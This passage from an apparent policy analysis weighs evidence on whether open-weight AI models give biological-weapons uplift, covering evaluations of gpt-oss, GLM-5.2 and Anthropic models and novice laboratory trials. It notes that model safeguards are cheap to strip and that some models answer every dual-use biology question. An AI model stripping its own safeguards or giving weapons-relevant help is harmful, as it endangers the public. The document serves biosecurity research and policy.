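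Several of the differences are too small to mean much on their own. SecureBio gave every model only the 101 VCT questions that do not need images, because gpt-oss cannot process them. With so few questions, a score of 40% has a margin of error of nearly ten points either way, so a lead of three to five points on the VCT alone could easily be chance. The average across four tests is more reliable, but Wallace and colleagues still caution that their estimates of marginal risk are noisy. The experts' 22% is also not exactly comparable to these scores, because the experts took the full test, including the questions with images.

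Wallace and colleagues also may not have found the limit of what gpt-oss could do. They describe their training data as small and incomplete, and say that more elaborate software around the model might have raised its scores. But having several copies of the model vote on each answer, one obvious way of using more computation, made no difference. They measured only test scores, which don't reflect how easy a model is to run or how often it invents facts.

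METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss. It did not test the model itself or judge whether OpenAI should release it. OpenAI showed the reviewers an early draft with results for o4-mini and asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR says this process did not change its conclusions, although OpenAI had it remove a reference to the confidential draft.

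METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine. In its table, METR counts eight as implemented, including five of the urgent ones, and considers the sixth partly addressed. The review improved at least one test. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overstated models' abilities, so OpenAI corrected the test and reran every model. OpenAI adopted only two of METR's six suggestions for further tests.

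ProtocolQA received this attention because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on OpenAI's three other biology tests. METR therefore thought ProtocolQA might determine whether a model counted as "High". OpenAI only partly met the urgent recommendation to explain what would count as "High". It told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but did not share them or the reasons for them.

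Outsiders therefore know that OpenAI placed o3 below the "High" threshold, but not how far below. Because the further-trained gpt-oss was close to o3, they also cannot tell how near an open-weight model had come to that threshold. By then OpenAI was already treating a more capable product, ChatGPT Agent, as "High".

METR also notes a case outside OpenAI's assumptions about the attacker. A biology company with more money than the assumed attacker might extensively retrain an open-weight model for its own legitimate work and then publish it. The published model would then have more biological knowledge than any version the original developer had tested.

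### Open-weight models since gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues expected their findings to become outdated. They wrote that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open-weight models might reach the "High" level. DeepSeek R1, Meta's Llama models and gpt-oss are no longer the best models that people can download, so tests of them are weak evidence about the models that a cap adopted in late 2026 would leave in circulation.

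The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards agency, found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). CAISI judged its overall capabilities to be similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a closed-weight model from December 2025.

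CAISI ran two general science tests that cover biology, physics and chemistry, but it did not publish a score for biological knowledge. One test, GPQA Diamond, consists of multiple-choice questions that experts answer correctly and most non-experts get wrong. The other is the part of FrontierScience based on international science olympiads.

| Model | Weights | FrontierScience | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
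| GLM-5.2 | Open | 74.5% | 91.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 73.5% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Closed | 79.0% | 95.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | Closed | 79.5% | 90.9% |
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Closed | 83.0% | 92.9% |

All five models score above 90% on GPQA Diamond, which leaves little room to tell them apart, and GLM-5.2 scores slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.8. The gaps on FrontierScience are larger, but each score there has an error of about three points. GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by 4.5 points, which could be chance, and Mythos Preview by 8.5 points, which is less likely to be. On written science questions, the best open-weight models of mid-2026 were close to most of the leading closed-weight ones.

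Science exams provide only indirect evidence about virology, but it is still useful. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in biology in July 2025, and GLM-5.2 is about as capable overall as a model that OpenAI released five months later. If its knowledge of biology has kept pace with its other abilities, anyone can now download a model that OpenAI would probably have put under its strictest biological safeguards of 2025, if only as a precaution.

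The non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on cyber and biology tasks and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relied on a report by TechCrunch. SaferAI also found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks, which concerned knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish testing it on cyber tasks.

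SaferAI's finding is the most direct public evidence on a recent open-weight model, but "a few months" is a loose measure because a time lag doesn't show how many more questions the better model answers correctly. The difference in knowledge could be large if closed-weight models improved quickly in biology over those months, or almost nothing if they had already reached the top of the available tests.

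RAND, an American policy research institute, also tested several open-weight models. In an October 2026 interview, Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist who leads its research on AI and biotechnology, described their capabilities as "quite comparable to those of frontier models". Her team also found that removing the models' safeguards was easy and cheap. She did not name the models or give their scores in the interview, so it is hard to know how close they are to frontier models, especially since models that score similarly on an easy test can differ widely on a hard one.

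RAND, SaferAI and CAISI used different tests. All three found leading open-weight models close to the closed frontier, and none found a serious gap in biological knowledge. The evidence therefore supports the first half of the objection's opening claim. People can already download models with a great deal of expert knowledge about biology, including knowledge that is hard to find in textbooks. It is less certain whether these models can now find mistakes in laboratory procedures. Open-weight models still lagged behind good experts at this in August 2025, and general science scores cannot settle whether they have improved enough since.

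### Tests of refusals and tests of knowledge

Some recent evaluations described as covering biology or biosecurity do not measure knowledge. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a private set of sensitive biological questions and recorded how often it answered and how much relevant detail it gave. GLM-5.2 answered less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so a wrong answer would have counted as much as an equally detailed right one.

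SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports a larger test of the same kind. SecureBio gave 52 models from ten developers one set of questions that a model should decline and another that it should always answer. The least cautious model refused fewer than 10% of the dangerous questions, and the most cautious refused almost all of them. No open-weight model came close to that highest refusal rate.

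These results matter less for open-weight models because users can remove the refusals. An open-weight model that refuses nearly everything and one that refuses nothing could be equally useful to a capable attacker, even though their BioTIER scores would be at opposite extremes.

Refusals also distort tests of knowledge, as the zero for gpt-oss on Gryphon Free Response showed. OpenAI could avoid this problem with o3 because it had a version of the model that did not refuse. Outside evaluators usually lack such versions of other companies' closed-weight models, so they may underestimate what those models know and make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. CAISI tested the science knowledge of the American models with their developers' external filters switched off, but the refusals built into the models remained. Refusals should have little effect on scores for ordinary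 science questions, but they could have a much larger effect on the kind of virology that closed-weight models now decline to discuss.

### How little developers have measured

Published tests of other recent open-weight models provide little information about their knowledge of biology. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American government institutes, concentrated on cyberattacks and did not report on biology. CAISI's scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro cover science in general.

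Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) in July 2025 and a new version, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), the following February. The 2025 report included biological and chemical dangers among its seven areas. Both versions came out before GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so neither covers the newest models.

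Developers could fill this gap before they publish the weights, but few do. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, written for RAND, that developers mostly use evaluation methods designed for closed-weight models, which miss the particular risks of open ones. They proposed methods suited to open-weight models and reviewed 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026 to see how many developers already used them. One family met all four of the standards they applied, and most met none.

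A family that fails these standards is not necessarily dangerous, since many of the 37 may know too little biology to matter. But nobody can tell which ones from tests that were not designed to show this. A review of the most capable families would be more informative than a count of all of them.

Z.ai helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues, but according to The Next Web, it published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. Tse and colleagues argue that developers of open-weight models should respond to warning signs at a lower level of capability than developers of closed-weight models. They also note that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specific to open-weight models.

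Neither side of the dispute over a cap can say how much a future model would add without knowing what the released models can already do, which has not been measured well. Tests tend to understate their abilities. A high score is good evidence that a model has the knowledge, but a low one may reflect a refusal, poor questions or too little effort to bring out what the model can do. As the gpt-oss study shows, a better measurement would require giving the leading open-weight models the same further training and web access, then running them all on the same biology tests. Even OpenAI did this for only one model, which is now more than a year old.

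## Whether a model's knowledge becomes practical help

A novice still has to know what to ask a model, notice when an answer is wrong, and carry out the correct procedure by hand, however extensive the model's knowledge of biology. Researchers have tested novices on written problems and in real laboratories, and AI models helped them far more with the written problems.

### Novices on written tests

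SecureBio and the American company Scale AI gave 57 novices problems from eight biology tests (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026). Ten had backgrounds such as English or philosophy. They worked on written questions over two months, alternating between questions on which they could use AI models and questions on which they had only the internet. The other 47 had studied science or engineering and could program. Most did a single long task, either with models or without.

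On the VCT, the virology troubleshooting test, the novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. The lower score is barely better than guessing, so the internet alone had helped them little. On a similar test about human pathogens, they scored 41.3% with models and 10.4% without. Across all the tests, Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is an odds ratio, and the novices' actual accuracy rose from about 5% without models to a little over 17% with them.

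The novices using models also beat the experts' average of 22.2% on the VCT. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. Some of the novices also had experience testing or prompting AI models. On a molecular biology test, the experts scored 32.5% and the novices 25.3%.

On one long virology task, models made no clear difference to novices' scores, which averaged 53.4% with models and 58.2% without. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they gave everyone the published paper behind the task, so nobody had to find it. Mistakes in the instructions and refusals by some models also affected this task, so the result is weak evidence. Still, it suggests that models helped novices on other tasks partly by helping them find the right source.

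The models scored higher alone than the novices who used them. The latest models score between 55% and 61% on the VCT on their own, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Some of these may be newer than the models the novices used, but models also outscored the novices on other tests. On LAB-Bench, for example, the best model scored 60.5% alone and the novices who used models scored 42.2%. Most of the novices tried to check what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from several models. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

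Zhang and colleagues name only closed-weight models: OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. The novices could also choose from a range of others. Nearly 90% of the novices with models gave no sign of trouble with safeguards, so the absence of refusals in an open-weight model would have made little difference to them.

### Novices in the laboratory

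*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of practical help, which its authors ran for the non-profit Active Site in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. They recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. After giving everyone four hours of training in using AI models, they randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

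The participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone, with harmless stand-ins, on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. They knew the goal of each task but had no instructions, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI. The main measure, which Hong and colleagues registered before the trial began, was the share of each group that completed all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and virus production.

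The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 for about the last two weeks. None was open-weight. The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous exchanges, were off, so in that respect the participants were in much the same position as someone running a downloaded model.

| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only | P value |
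|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Completed cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Completed cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% (51 of 64) | 62.5% (40 of 64) | 0.025 |

On the main measure, the models made no detectable difference, but very few participants succeeded in either group. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had expected 12% without and 27% with. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

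The results were clearer for cell culture, where more people succeeded. The AI group had a somewhat higher success rate and finished about six days sooner. The time saved is statistically significant among all participants, but the higher success rate is significant only among people who attended regularly. Hong and colleagues made several comparisons, so these two results are suggestive but not strong evidence of an effect.

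They then pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that models multiply a novice's chance of completing a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The true figure has a 95% probability of lying between 0.74 and 2.62 (the credible interval), so models might have reduced success by about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The analysis gives an 85.5% probability that models helped at least a little, and it makes a very large effect unlikely.

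Hong and colleagues did not find that small gains on single tasks added up to a large gain across several. They estimate that models multiplied the chance of completing all three core tasks by 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If the tasks were independent and models multiplied the chance of success at each by 1.4, the chance of completing all three would rise about 2.7 times. But the tasks were not independent, since a person who is good at one is probably good at the others.

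The AI group did get further. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 stages, and at 21 of these, the share of participants who reached the stage was larger in the AI group. A participant who was halfway through when the trial ended counted as a failure, but an attacker has no eight-week limit and might eventually finish. However, an attacker would first have to find a laboratory, equipment and materials, which the participants had from the start.

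*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory attempted a routine three-day procedure with bacteria. Five could use the internet and ChatGPT o1, a closed-weight OpenAI model, and the other five could use only the internet. On the first attempt, three people succeeded with the model and one without it. If the model made no difference, chance would still put at least three of the four successes in the group that had it about 26% of the time.

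After a second attempt, four of the five people with the model had succeeded. The paper reports three of five for the other group but describes only two successes there. Experts helped participants in both groups when they got stuck, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Romero-Severson and colleagues call their results consistent with uplift but do not claim to have demonstrated it.

They recommend choosing a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, because an easy task leaves no room for improvement. Hong and colleagues had the opposite problem, because their core tasks were too hard for nearly everyone in both groups. Romero-Severson and colleagues would rather researchers record exactly where people get stuck than aim for statistical significance, which they think such studies will seldom reach.

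Neither laboratory trial used an open-weight model, so both provide only indirect evidence about such models. The leading open-weight models of mid-2025 had somewhat less biological knowledge than the best closed ones, and probably would not have helped the participants more. Open-weight models released since then are stronger. For instance, GLM-5.2 is about as capable overall as a closed-weight model from December 2025, newer than any model in Hong and colleagues' trial. The trial may therefore understate the help a novice could get today from a model running on their own computer.

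By October 2026, nobody had published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. Someone who helped run Hong and colleagues' trial wrote in a note published by METR (2026) that it took a team of four more than a year, and that the main obstacle to more trials is a shortage of talented people, especially people who can run operations, rather than money. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, a summary of the same note, recommends a new trial every six months if possible. At the current pace, developers have already replaced the tested models by the time each result appears.

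### Why high scores did not carry over

Hong and colleagues chose models for their high scores on tests such as the VCT and ProtocolQA. The novices' poor results could have come from their lack of manual skill, their inexperience with AI or the quality of the advice, and some evidence supports each explanation.

Manual skill is hard to learn from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how a healthy culture looks or how to handle equipment without contaminating it. Over the weeks, participants with AI models came to see them as less helpful, while those without them became more convinced that the models would have helped. Experts expected cell culture to be difficult because scientists traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group completed it without a teacher or AI. So at least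 some of the skill thought to keep novices out of biology is easier to acquire than experts had assumed.

The participants may also have used the models badly. Some hardly used them at all, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph. But poor use doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because heavier use did not predict success in cell culture. Hong and colleagues suggest that using the models well may take more skill than the participants gained from their short training. Novices often can't spot a bad answer or ask a better question the way experts can.

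The models also frequently suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials for molecular cloning. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups' requests were correct about equally often. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

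In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), the SecureBio and RAND team of Rodriguez, Mak and Admans analysed the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice and concluded that a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. Their summary chart shows advice becoming more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. In its example, a mid-2025 model recommends the wrong materials and method, and a 2026 model gets both right.

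This is the best available evidence about why the novices failed, and it suggests that better models would have helped them more, but it can't show how much more. A novice who avoids one mistake may make another at the next stage, and advice that a researcher marks as correct may still confuse a beginner. To find out, someone would have to give the 2026 models to novices in a laboratory.

### What test scores are worth

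Critics had questioned the link between test scores and danger before either laboratory trial appeared. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin and colleagues reviewed the existing research and judged much of it speculative or methodologically immature. They found no good evidence of an immediate risk from the models of the time. In a 2025 review for the research institute Epoch AI, Ho and Berg examined AI companies' biological evaluations. Hong and colleagues cite that review when they say that written tests leave out the manual skill laboratory work requires.

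Hong and colleagues' trial gave critics a concrete example, in which models with excellent test scores produced no detectable gain in the work those scores were supposed to predict. The trial does not show that the tests are worthless, since Zhang and colleagues found a large gain in what novices could do on paper, which is what the tests measure. But it is a mistake to treat that gain as an equal gain in the ability to make something.

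SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* defends testing by ranking evidence from weakest to strongest: theoretical arguments, tests of models, real-world uplift studies, and actual attacks or near misses. SecureBio accepts that uplift studies are more convincing than tests and that nobody understands well how test scores relate to potential harm. But a good uplift study costs millions of dollars, while a test costs tens to hundreds of thousands to develop and much less to run on each new model. SecureBio argues that critics who dismiss tests altogether are demanding evidence that nobody can afford to produce as fast as new models appear.

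SecureBio also argues that tests can rule a danger out. If a model does badly even after researchers have tried hard to bring out its abilities, it probably cannot help much with the corresponding real task. This is sensible, but it no longer applies to the leading models, which do well on most of the tests. After Hong and colleagues' trial, a high score can't establish the danger either, so written tests now leave largely open whether the strongest released models can give practical help.

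Uplift studies can mislead too. SecureBio warns that a study with the wrong participants, tasks or length may fail to detect a risk, leading people to conclude that there is none. It expects the first people to misuse AI for a biological attack to be those who were almost capable of one already and needed only a little extra help. Neither laboratory trial included anyone like that. Trained people can judge a model's answers better than novices can, so results from novices may be a poor guide to how much a model would help them.

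Some researchers test people by having them write attack plans, which is cheaper than laboratory work and closer to a real attack than answering exam questions. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, ran such a test for Amazon, using chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. Participants with only a little relevant education wrote plans using either a model or an ordinary search engine, and experts graded the plans without knowing which group they came from. The researchers looked for material uplift, an improvement that was both statistically significant and large enough to matter. Some plans written with a model received ratings equivalent to expert instruction, but the researchers confirmed material uplift only in the radiological scenarios.

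Gupta and colleagues also recount a RAND experiment with models from the summer of 2023, in which 15 teams planned biological attacks with or without AI. It found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. Both studies show that models can produce impressive text without a confirmed benefit to the user. However, an expert's rating of a written plan is only a judgement about what would happen, since no one has tried the plan.

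SecureBio proposes connecting the two kinds of evidence. Researchers could take the mistakes that people made in an uplift study, write test questions about the same problems, and see whether newer models get them right. If scores on those questions tracked success in the laboratory, researchers could use them to estimate uplift cheaply for every new model. Rodriguez and colleagues' comparison of older and newer advice is a step in this direction. Developers are also making their tests more like laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data, because tests built on figures selected for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of real results.

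### Two readings of the same result

If Hong and colleagues' main result is right, the models of mid-2025 gave novices almost no practical help. A supporter of a cap can conclude from this that the dangerous models have yet to arrive, while an opponent can conclude that AI advice will never matter much.

A simple model shows how one result can support both. Suppose a novice succeeds only if the advice is good enough and they can also carry it out:

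chance of success = a × h

Here *a* is the chance that the advice is good enough, and *h* is the chance that the novice can carry out good advice with the skill, equipment and time they have. The numbers below are invented.

| | Advice is the main obstacle | Carrying it out is the main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that advice from the internet is good enough | 10% | 60% |
| Chance that a current model's advice is good enough | 12% | 72% |
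| Chance of carrying out good advice | 60% | 10% |
| Success with the internet only | 6% | 6% |
| Success with a current model | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Success with a future model whose advice is good enough 90% of the time | 54% | 9% |

In both columns, a trial would compare success rates of 6% and 7.2%. With 77 people in each group, that is a difference of about one person, too small to distinguish from no difference. The future model's effect, however, depends heavily on the main obstacle. If the main obstacle is getting advice, the model raises a novice's chance of success from 7.2% to 54%. If it is carrying the advice out, the model raises the chance only to 9%, and even perfect advice could not raise it above 10%.

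Whether the main obstacle is getting advice or carrying it out, the objection's first step is false, because current models barely help. If the main obstacle is getting advice, the fourth step, that future models would add little, is also false, and a cap could prevent a great deal of harm. If it is carrying the advice out, the fourth step is true. The conclusion that a cap adds little protection still holds in that case, because future models would add little help, not because the cap comes too late.

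Materials and motive are further obstacles to an attack. The trial could not measure either, because it supplied the materials and its participants were volunteers doing harmless work. If only one in ten would-be attackers could get the materials, every success rate in the table would fall to a tenth of its value. The future model would still multiply the risk by the same factor, but a cap would prevent only a tenth as many attacks.

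Forecasters seem to expect such obstacles to absorb much of any gain in the laboratory. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they associated a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak with a future repeat of the trial finding that models made novices five times as likely to succeed. That is much less than a fivefold increase, but doubling that risk would still be very serious. The forecast may also be wrong, since the same kinds of forecasters overestimated how well both groups would do in the trial itself.

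The evidence so far somewhat supports the view that poor advice was a large part of the problem. The models often gave bad advice, Rodriguez and colleagues' chart shows newer models giving better advice, and many novices learned cell culture without a teacher. The participants' preference for YouTube is evidence against this view. The finding that heavier use of AI did not predict success fits either explanation, because using a model more would also do little good if its advice was often wrong.

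Advice has improved since mid-2025, and so have open-weight models. If bad advice was the main obstacle, the released models of late 2026 may already give the practical help that the trial did not find. The objection's first step could then have been false in the summer of 2025 but true by late 2026, and a cap would prevent only further gains.

Practical help could also grow without a new training run. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study got much less out of the models than the models could produce alone, so people may get more from the same models as they learn to use them. Hong and colleagues mention software that guides users through their questions, displays that show them what to do, and tools that automate laboratory work. Such tools could make manual skill less of an obstacle, and a cap on training would not stop anyone from building them around models that people already have.

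### What would separate the two readings

Researchers could find out which obstacle matters more by keeping the novices, the laboratory and the materials the same and changing only the advice. One group would use only the internet. Another could question an experienced biologist, who would answer in writing but not handle the equipment or demonstrate anything. If the second group still almost always failed, better written advice from any source would be unlikely to help novices much. If about half of the second group succeeded, as in the first column of the table, bad advice must have been holding the first group back.

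This comparison could be fairly small if better advice has a large effect. If success rates were 6% and 54%, about twenty people in each group would be enough to show the difference. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% with reasonable reliability would take roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. A small trial that found no difference would therefore rule out a very large effect but not a moderate one.

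Two more groups would make the trial directly relevant to a cap. One would use the best open-weight model with its refusals removed, and the other would use the newest closed-weight model without safeguards. The difference between the internet group and the open-weight group would measure the help that is already public, which the objection's first step is about. The difference between the open-weight group and the group with the biologist would roughly show how much help is left to add, though a future model might give better advice than any one biologist. If the closed-weight group did much better than the open-weight group, some of that additional help would already exist in closed-weight models.

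## Whether each further gain in capability still matters

The fourth step of the objection is that future models would add little to the help already available. Nobody has run the trial that would measure how much help is left to add, so the dispute depends on how people expect risk to rise as models improve. People who agree about today's models can therefore reach opposite conclusions about a cap.

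### Three ways risk could rise

Suppose the best released model scores 50 on a capability scale. With a cap, open-weight models stay at 50, and without one they reach 80. Risk runs from 0 to 1 on an arbitrary scale, and all the numbers are invented.

| How risk rises with capability | Risk at 50 (cap) | Risk at 80 (no cap) | Risk the cap prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadily | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
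| It has nearly levelled off | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Sharply, at a threshold of 70 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

Models gain 30 points of capability in every row, but the cap prevents seventeen times as much risk in the third row as in the second. The objection holds only if released models are already dangerous and future ones would add little danger, and only the second row meets both conditions. The cap still prevents a good deal of risk in the first row, where released models are dangerous, and almost all the risk in the third, where they are nearly harmless.

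Risk rises in all three rows, so in each case supporters of a cap are right that every further gain matters. But a cap has serious drawbacks, and a government might accept them to prevent a 0.30 increase in risk but not a 0.05 increase.

The third row ends at 0.90, where the second begins, so the two could be parts of one S-shaped curve. Risk would stay low for a long time, climb steeply and then flatten. A cap would prevent most of the danger if adopted at the bottom of the climb, but very little if adopted at the top. Some people who say a cap is urgent and some who say it comes too late may therefore have the same curve in mind and disagree only about how far along it the released models are.

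### Reasons to expect further increases

A model that makes fewer mistakes could help much more with a long project, because one uncorrected mistake can ruin the whole project. Suppose a project has ten equally difficult, independent stages, and a person must complete all of them. The table shows the person's chance of finishing with one try at each stage and with up to two.

| Chance of success per try | Finishes with one try per stage | Finishes with two tries per stage |
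|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3% | 39% |
| 80% | 11% | 66% |
| 90% | 35% | 90% |
| 99% | 90% | 99.9% |

With one try per stage, the last improvement, from 90% to 99%, adds the most, 55 percentage points. With two tries, most of the gain comes earlier, and the last improvement adds only about ten points. A new model could therefore help someone with little time or material much more than someone with enough of both to try again. Real stages are not independent, and Hong and colleagues' trial did not find that small gains on single tasks multiplied into a large gain overall, so the table probably exaggerates how sharply the overall chance of success rises.

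Future models could also help with more of the stages. Someone with good advice for eight of ten stages may still fail at the other two, and then the first eight gains produce no attack. A model that covered the last two would then seem to add an enormous amount, although it had improved no more than earlier models had.

A third reason is that more people may be able to use a later model's help. Suppose 100 people want to carry out an attack, five of them can get useful advice from today's models, and each of those five has a 10% chance of success. The expected number of successes is 0.5. If a later model is easy enough for 50 of them to use, the expected number rises to five, even though no one gets better advice than the first five already had.

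All of this assumes that the attacker wants to make a known weapon. Help with known weapons has a limit, because advice cannot get better than correct and complete. A model that could help design new threats would raise that limit, and risk could start to rise again after levelling off for known weapons. Defences designed for known threats might also work less well against new ones.

### Reasons to expect levelling off

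The main reason to expect levelling off is that much of what an attacker needs does not come from the model. An attacker must want to kill large numbers of people, get and pay for materials and equipment, learn hands-on skills, and avoid attention for months. Once a lack of advice no longer holds attackers back, better advice does not help them.

Such bottlenecks can lower the risk without stopping it from rising with capability, because a better model may still multiply whatever risk remains. To defend the fourth step, an objector has to show either that bottlenecks keep the risk so low that even a large multiple of it is tolerable, or that released models have already brought people as far as the bottleneck, so the next model would not help them further. A cap comes too late only in the second case.

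Some bottlenecks may also ease as models improve. Planning and purchasing depend partly on advice, which models can provide, and automated laboratories may reduce the need for hands-on skill. Motive seems the hardest for a model to change, though people who had dismissed an attack as impossible might reconsider if they believed AI had made it feasible.

### What Anthropic reports about its 2026 models

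Anthropic has published biological assessments of several closed-weight models it released within a few months of each other, and these provide some evidence of what extra capability adds. Its two thresholds cover both chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

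In its *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (9 June 2026), Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 but judges that it falls short of CB-2. Anthropic calls the second judgement much less clear than it was for earlier models. It thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards can give well-resourced attackers significant uplift, and that the model could probably speed up an expert team's work on a new biological weapon and materially raise the team's chances of success. Anthropic offers the same underlying model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with added classifiers that detect requests for advanced biology and pass them to a weaker model.

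The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from an exercise in plant biology. Six biologists with PhDs, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an expert in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all three teams with one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

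Anthropic takes this to mean that the model can make up for a lack of specialist knowledge on at least some tasks. But there were only six teams, and if the two kinds of team had been equally good, those without a specialist would still have taken the top two places one time in five. Every team also used Mythos 5, so nobody knows how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it.

Other tests gave similar results. On a test of predicting how unfamiliar biological sequences would behave, Mythos 5 scored above the 90th percentile of 57 human participants with relevant expertise. Experts who probed the model for dangerous help called it the strongest they had evaluated, and several said it had done work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant.

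Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 mainly because it rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new and because its strategic judgement was poor. It chose complicated designs over simple ones that were more likely to work, gave over-optimistic plans, and sometimes carried out a plan after identifying the flaw in it. It also underestimated how failures build up over a long project, as described in the ten-stage example. In a separate trial, five teams of three people used the model to plan catastrophic scenarios. They reported moderate to high uplift at most steps but less in acquiring and producing the weapon, and critical review found serious gaps in every plan.

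Better models seem likely to fix some of these weaknesses, which would make further gains valuable to an attacker. The smaller uplift in acquisition and production fits the view that physical bottlenecks will limit those gains. Anthropic also found that getting the best scientific work out of a model still takes substantial expertise in both the science and using language models. If later models required less expertise, many more people could benefit.

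Scores on written virology questions, however, did not rise from Mythos Preview to the later Mythos 5. Mythos Preview scored 57% on the VCT and Mythos 5 scored 56%, both far above the experts' 22% and above the 47% of Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic still reports significant gains between the two Mythos models across its biological and chemical tests as a whole. The gains came mostly in longer, more open-ended work, which a test of separate questions would miss. Experts' ratings of such work are more subjective than a test score, so the evidence for the gains is weaker than the evidence for the plateau.

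The AI commentator thezvi noticed a similar pattern in July in *Claude Opus 5*. He read the results as putting Claude Opus 5 marginally ahead of Mythos 5 on virology, although he considered it weaker on the most complex and dangerous tasks. His explanation was that virology tests seem to consist of individual steps, which may not require a very large model. If he is right, help with single steps could level off while help with a whole project kept improving.

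The latest assessment shows little change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model also reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, and did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Three months is too short to establish a plateau, particularly as Opus 5.5 belongs to a cheaper line of models than Mythos. Still, Opus 5.5 did better at many other kinds of work without a comparable advance in dangerous biology.

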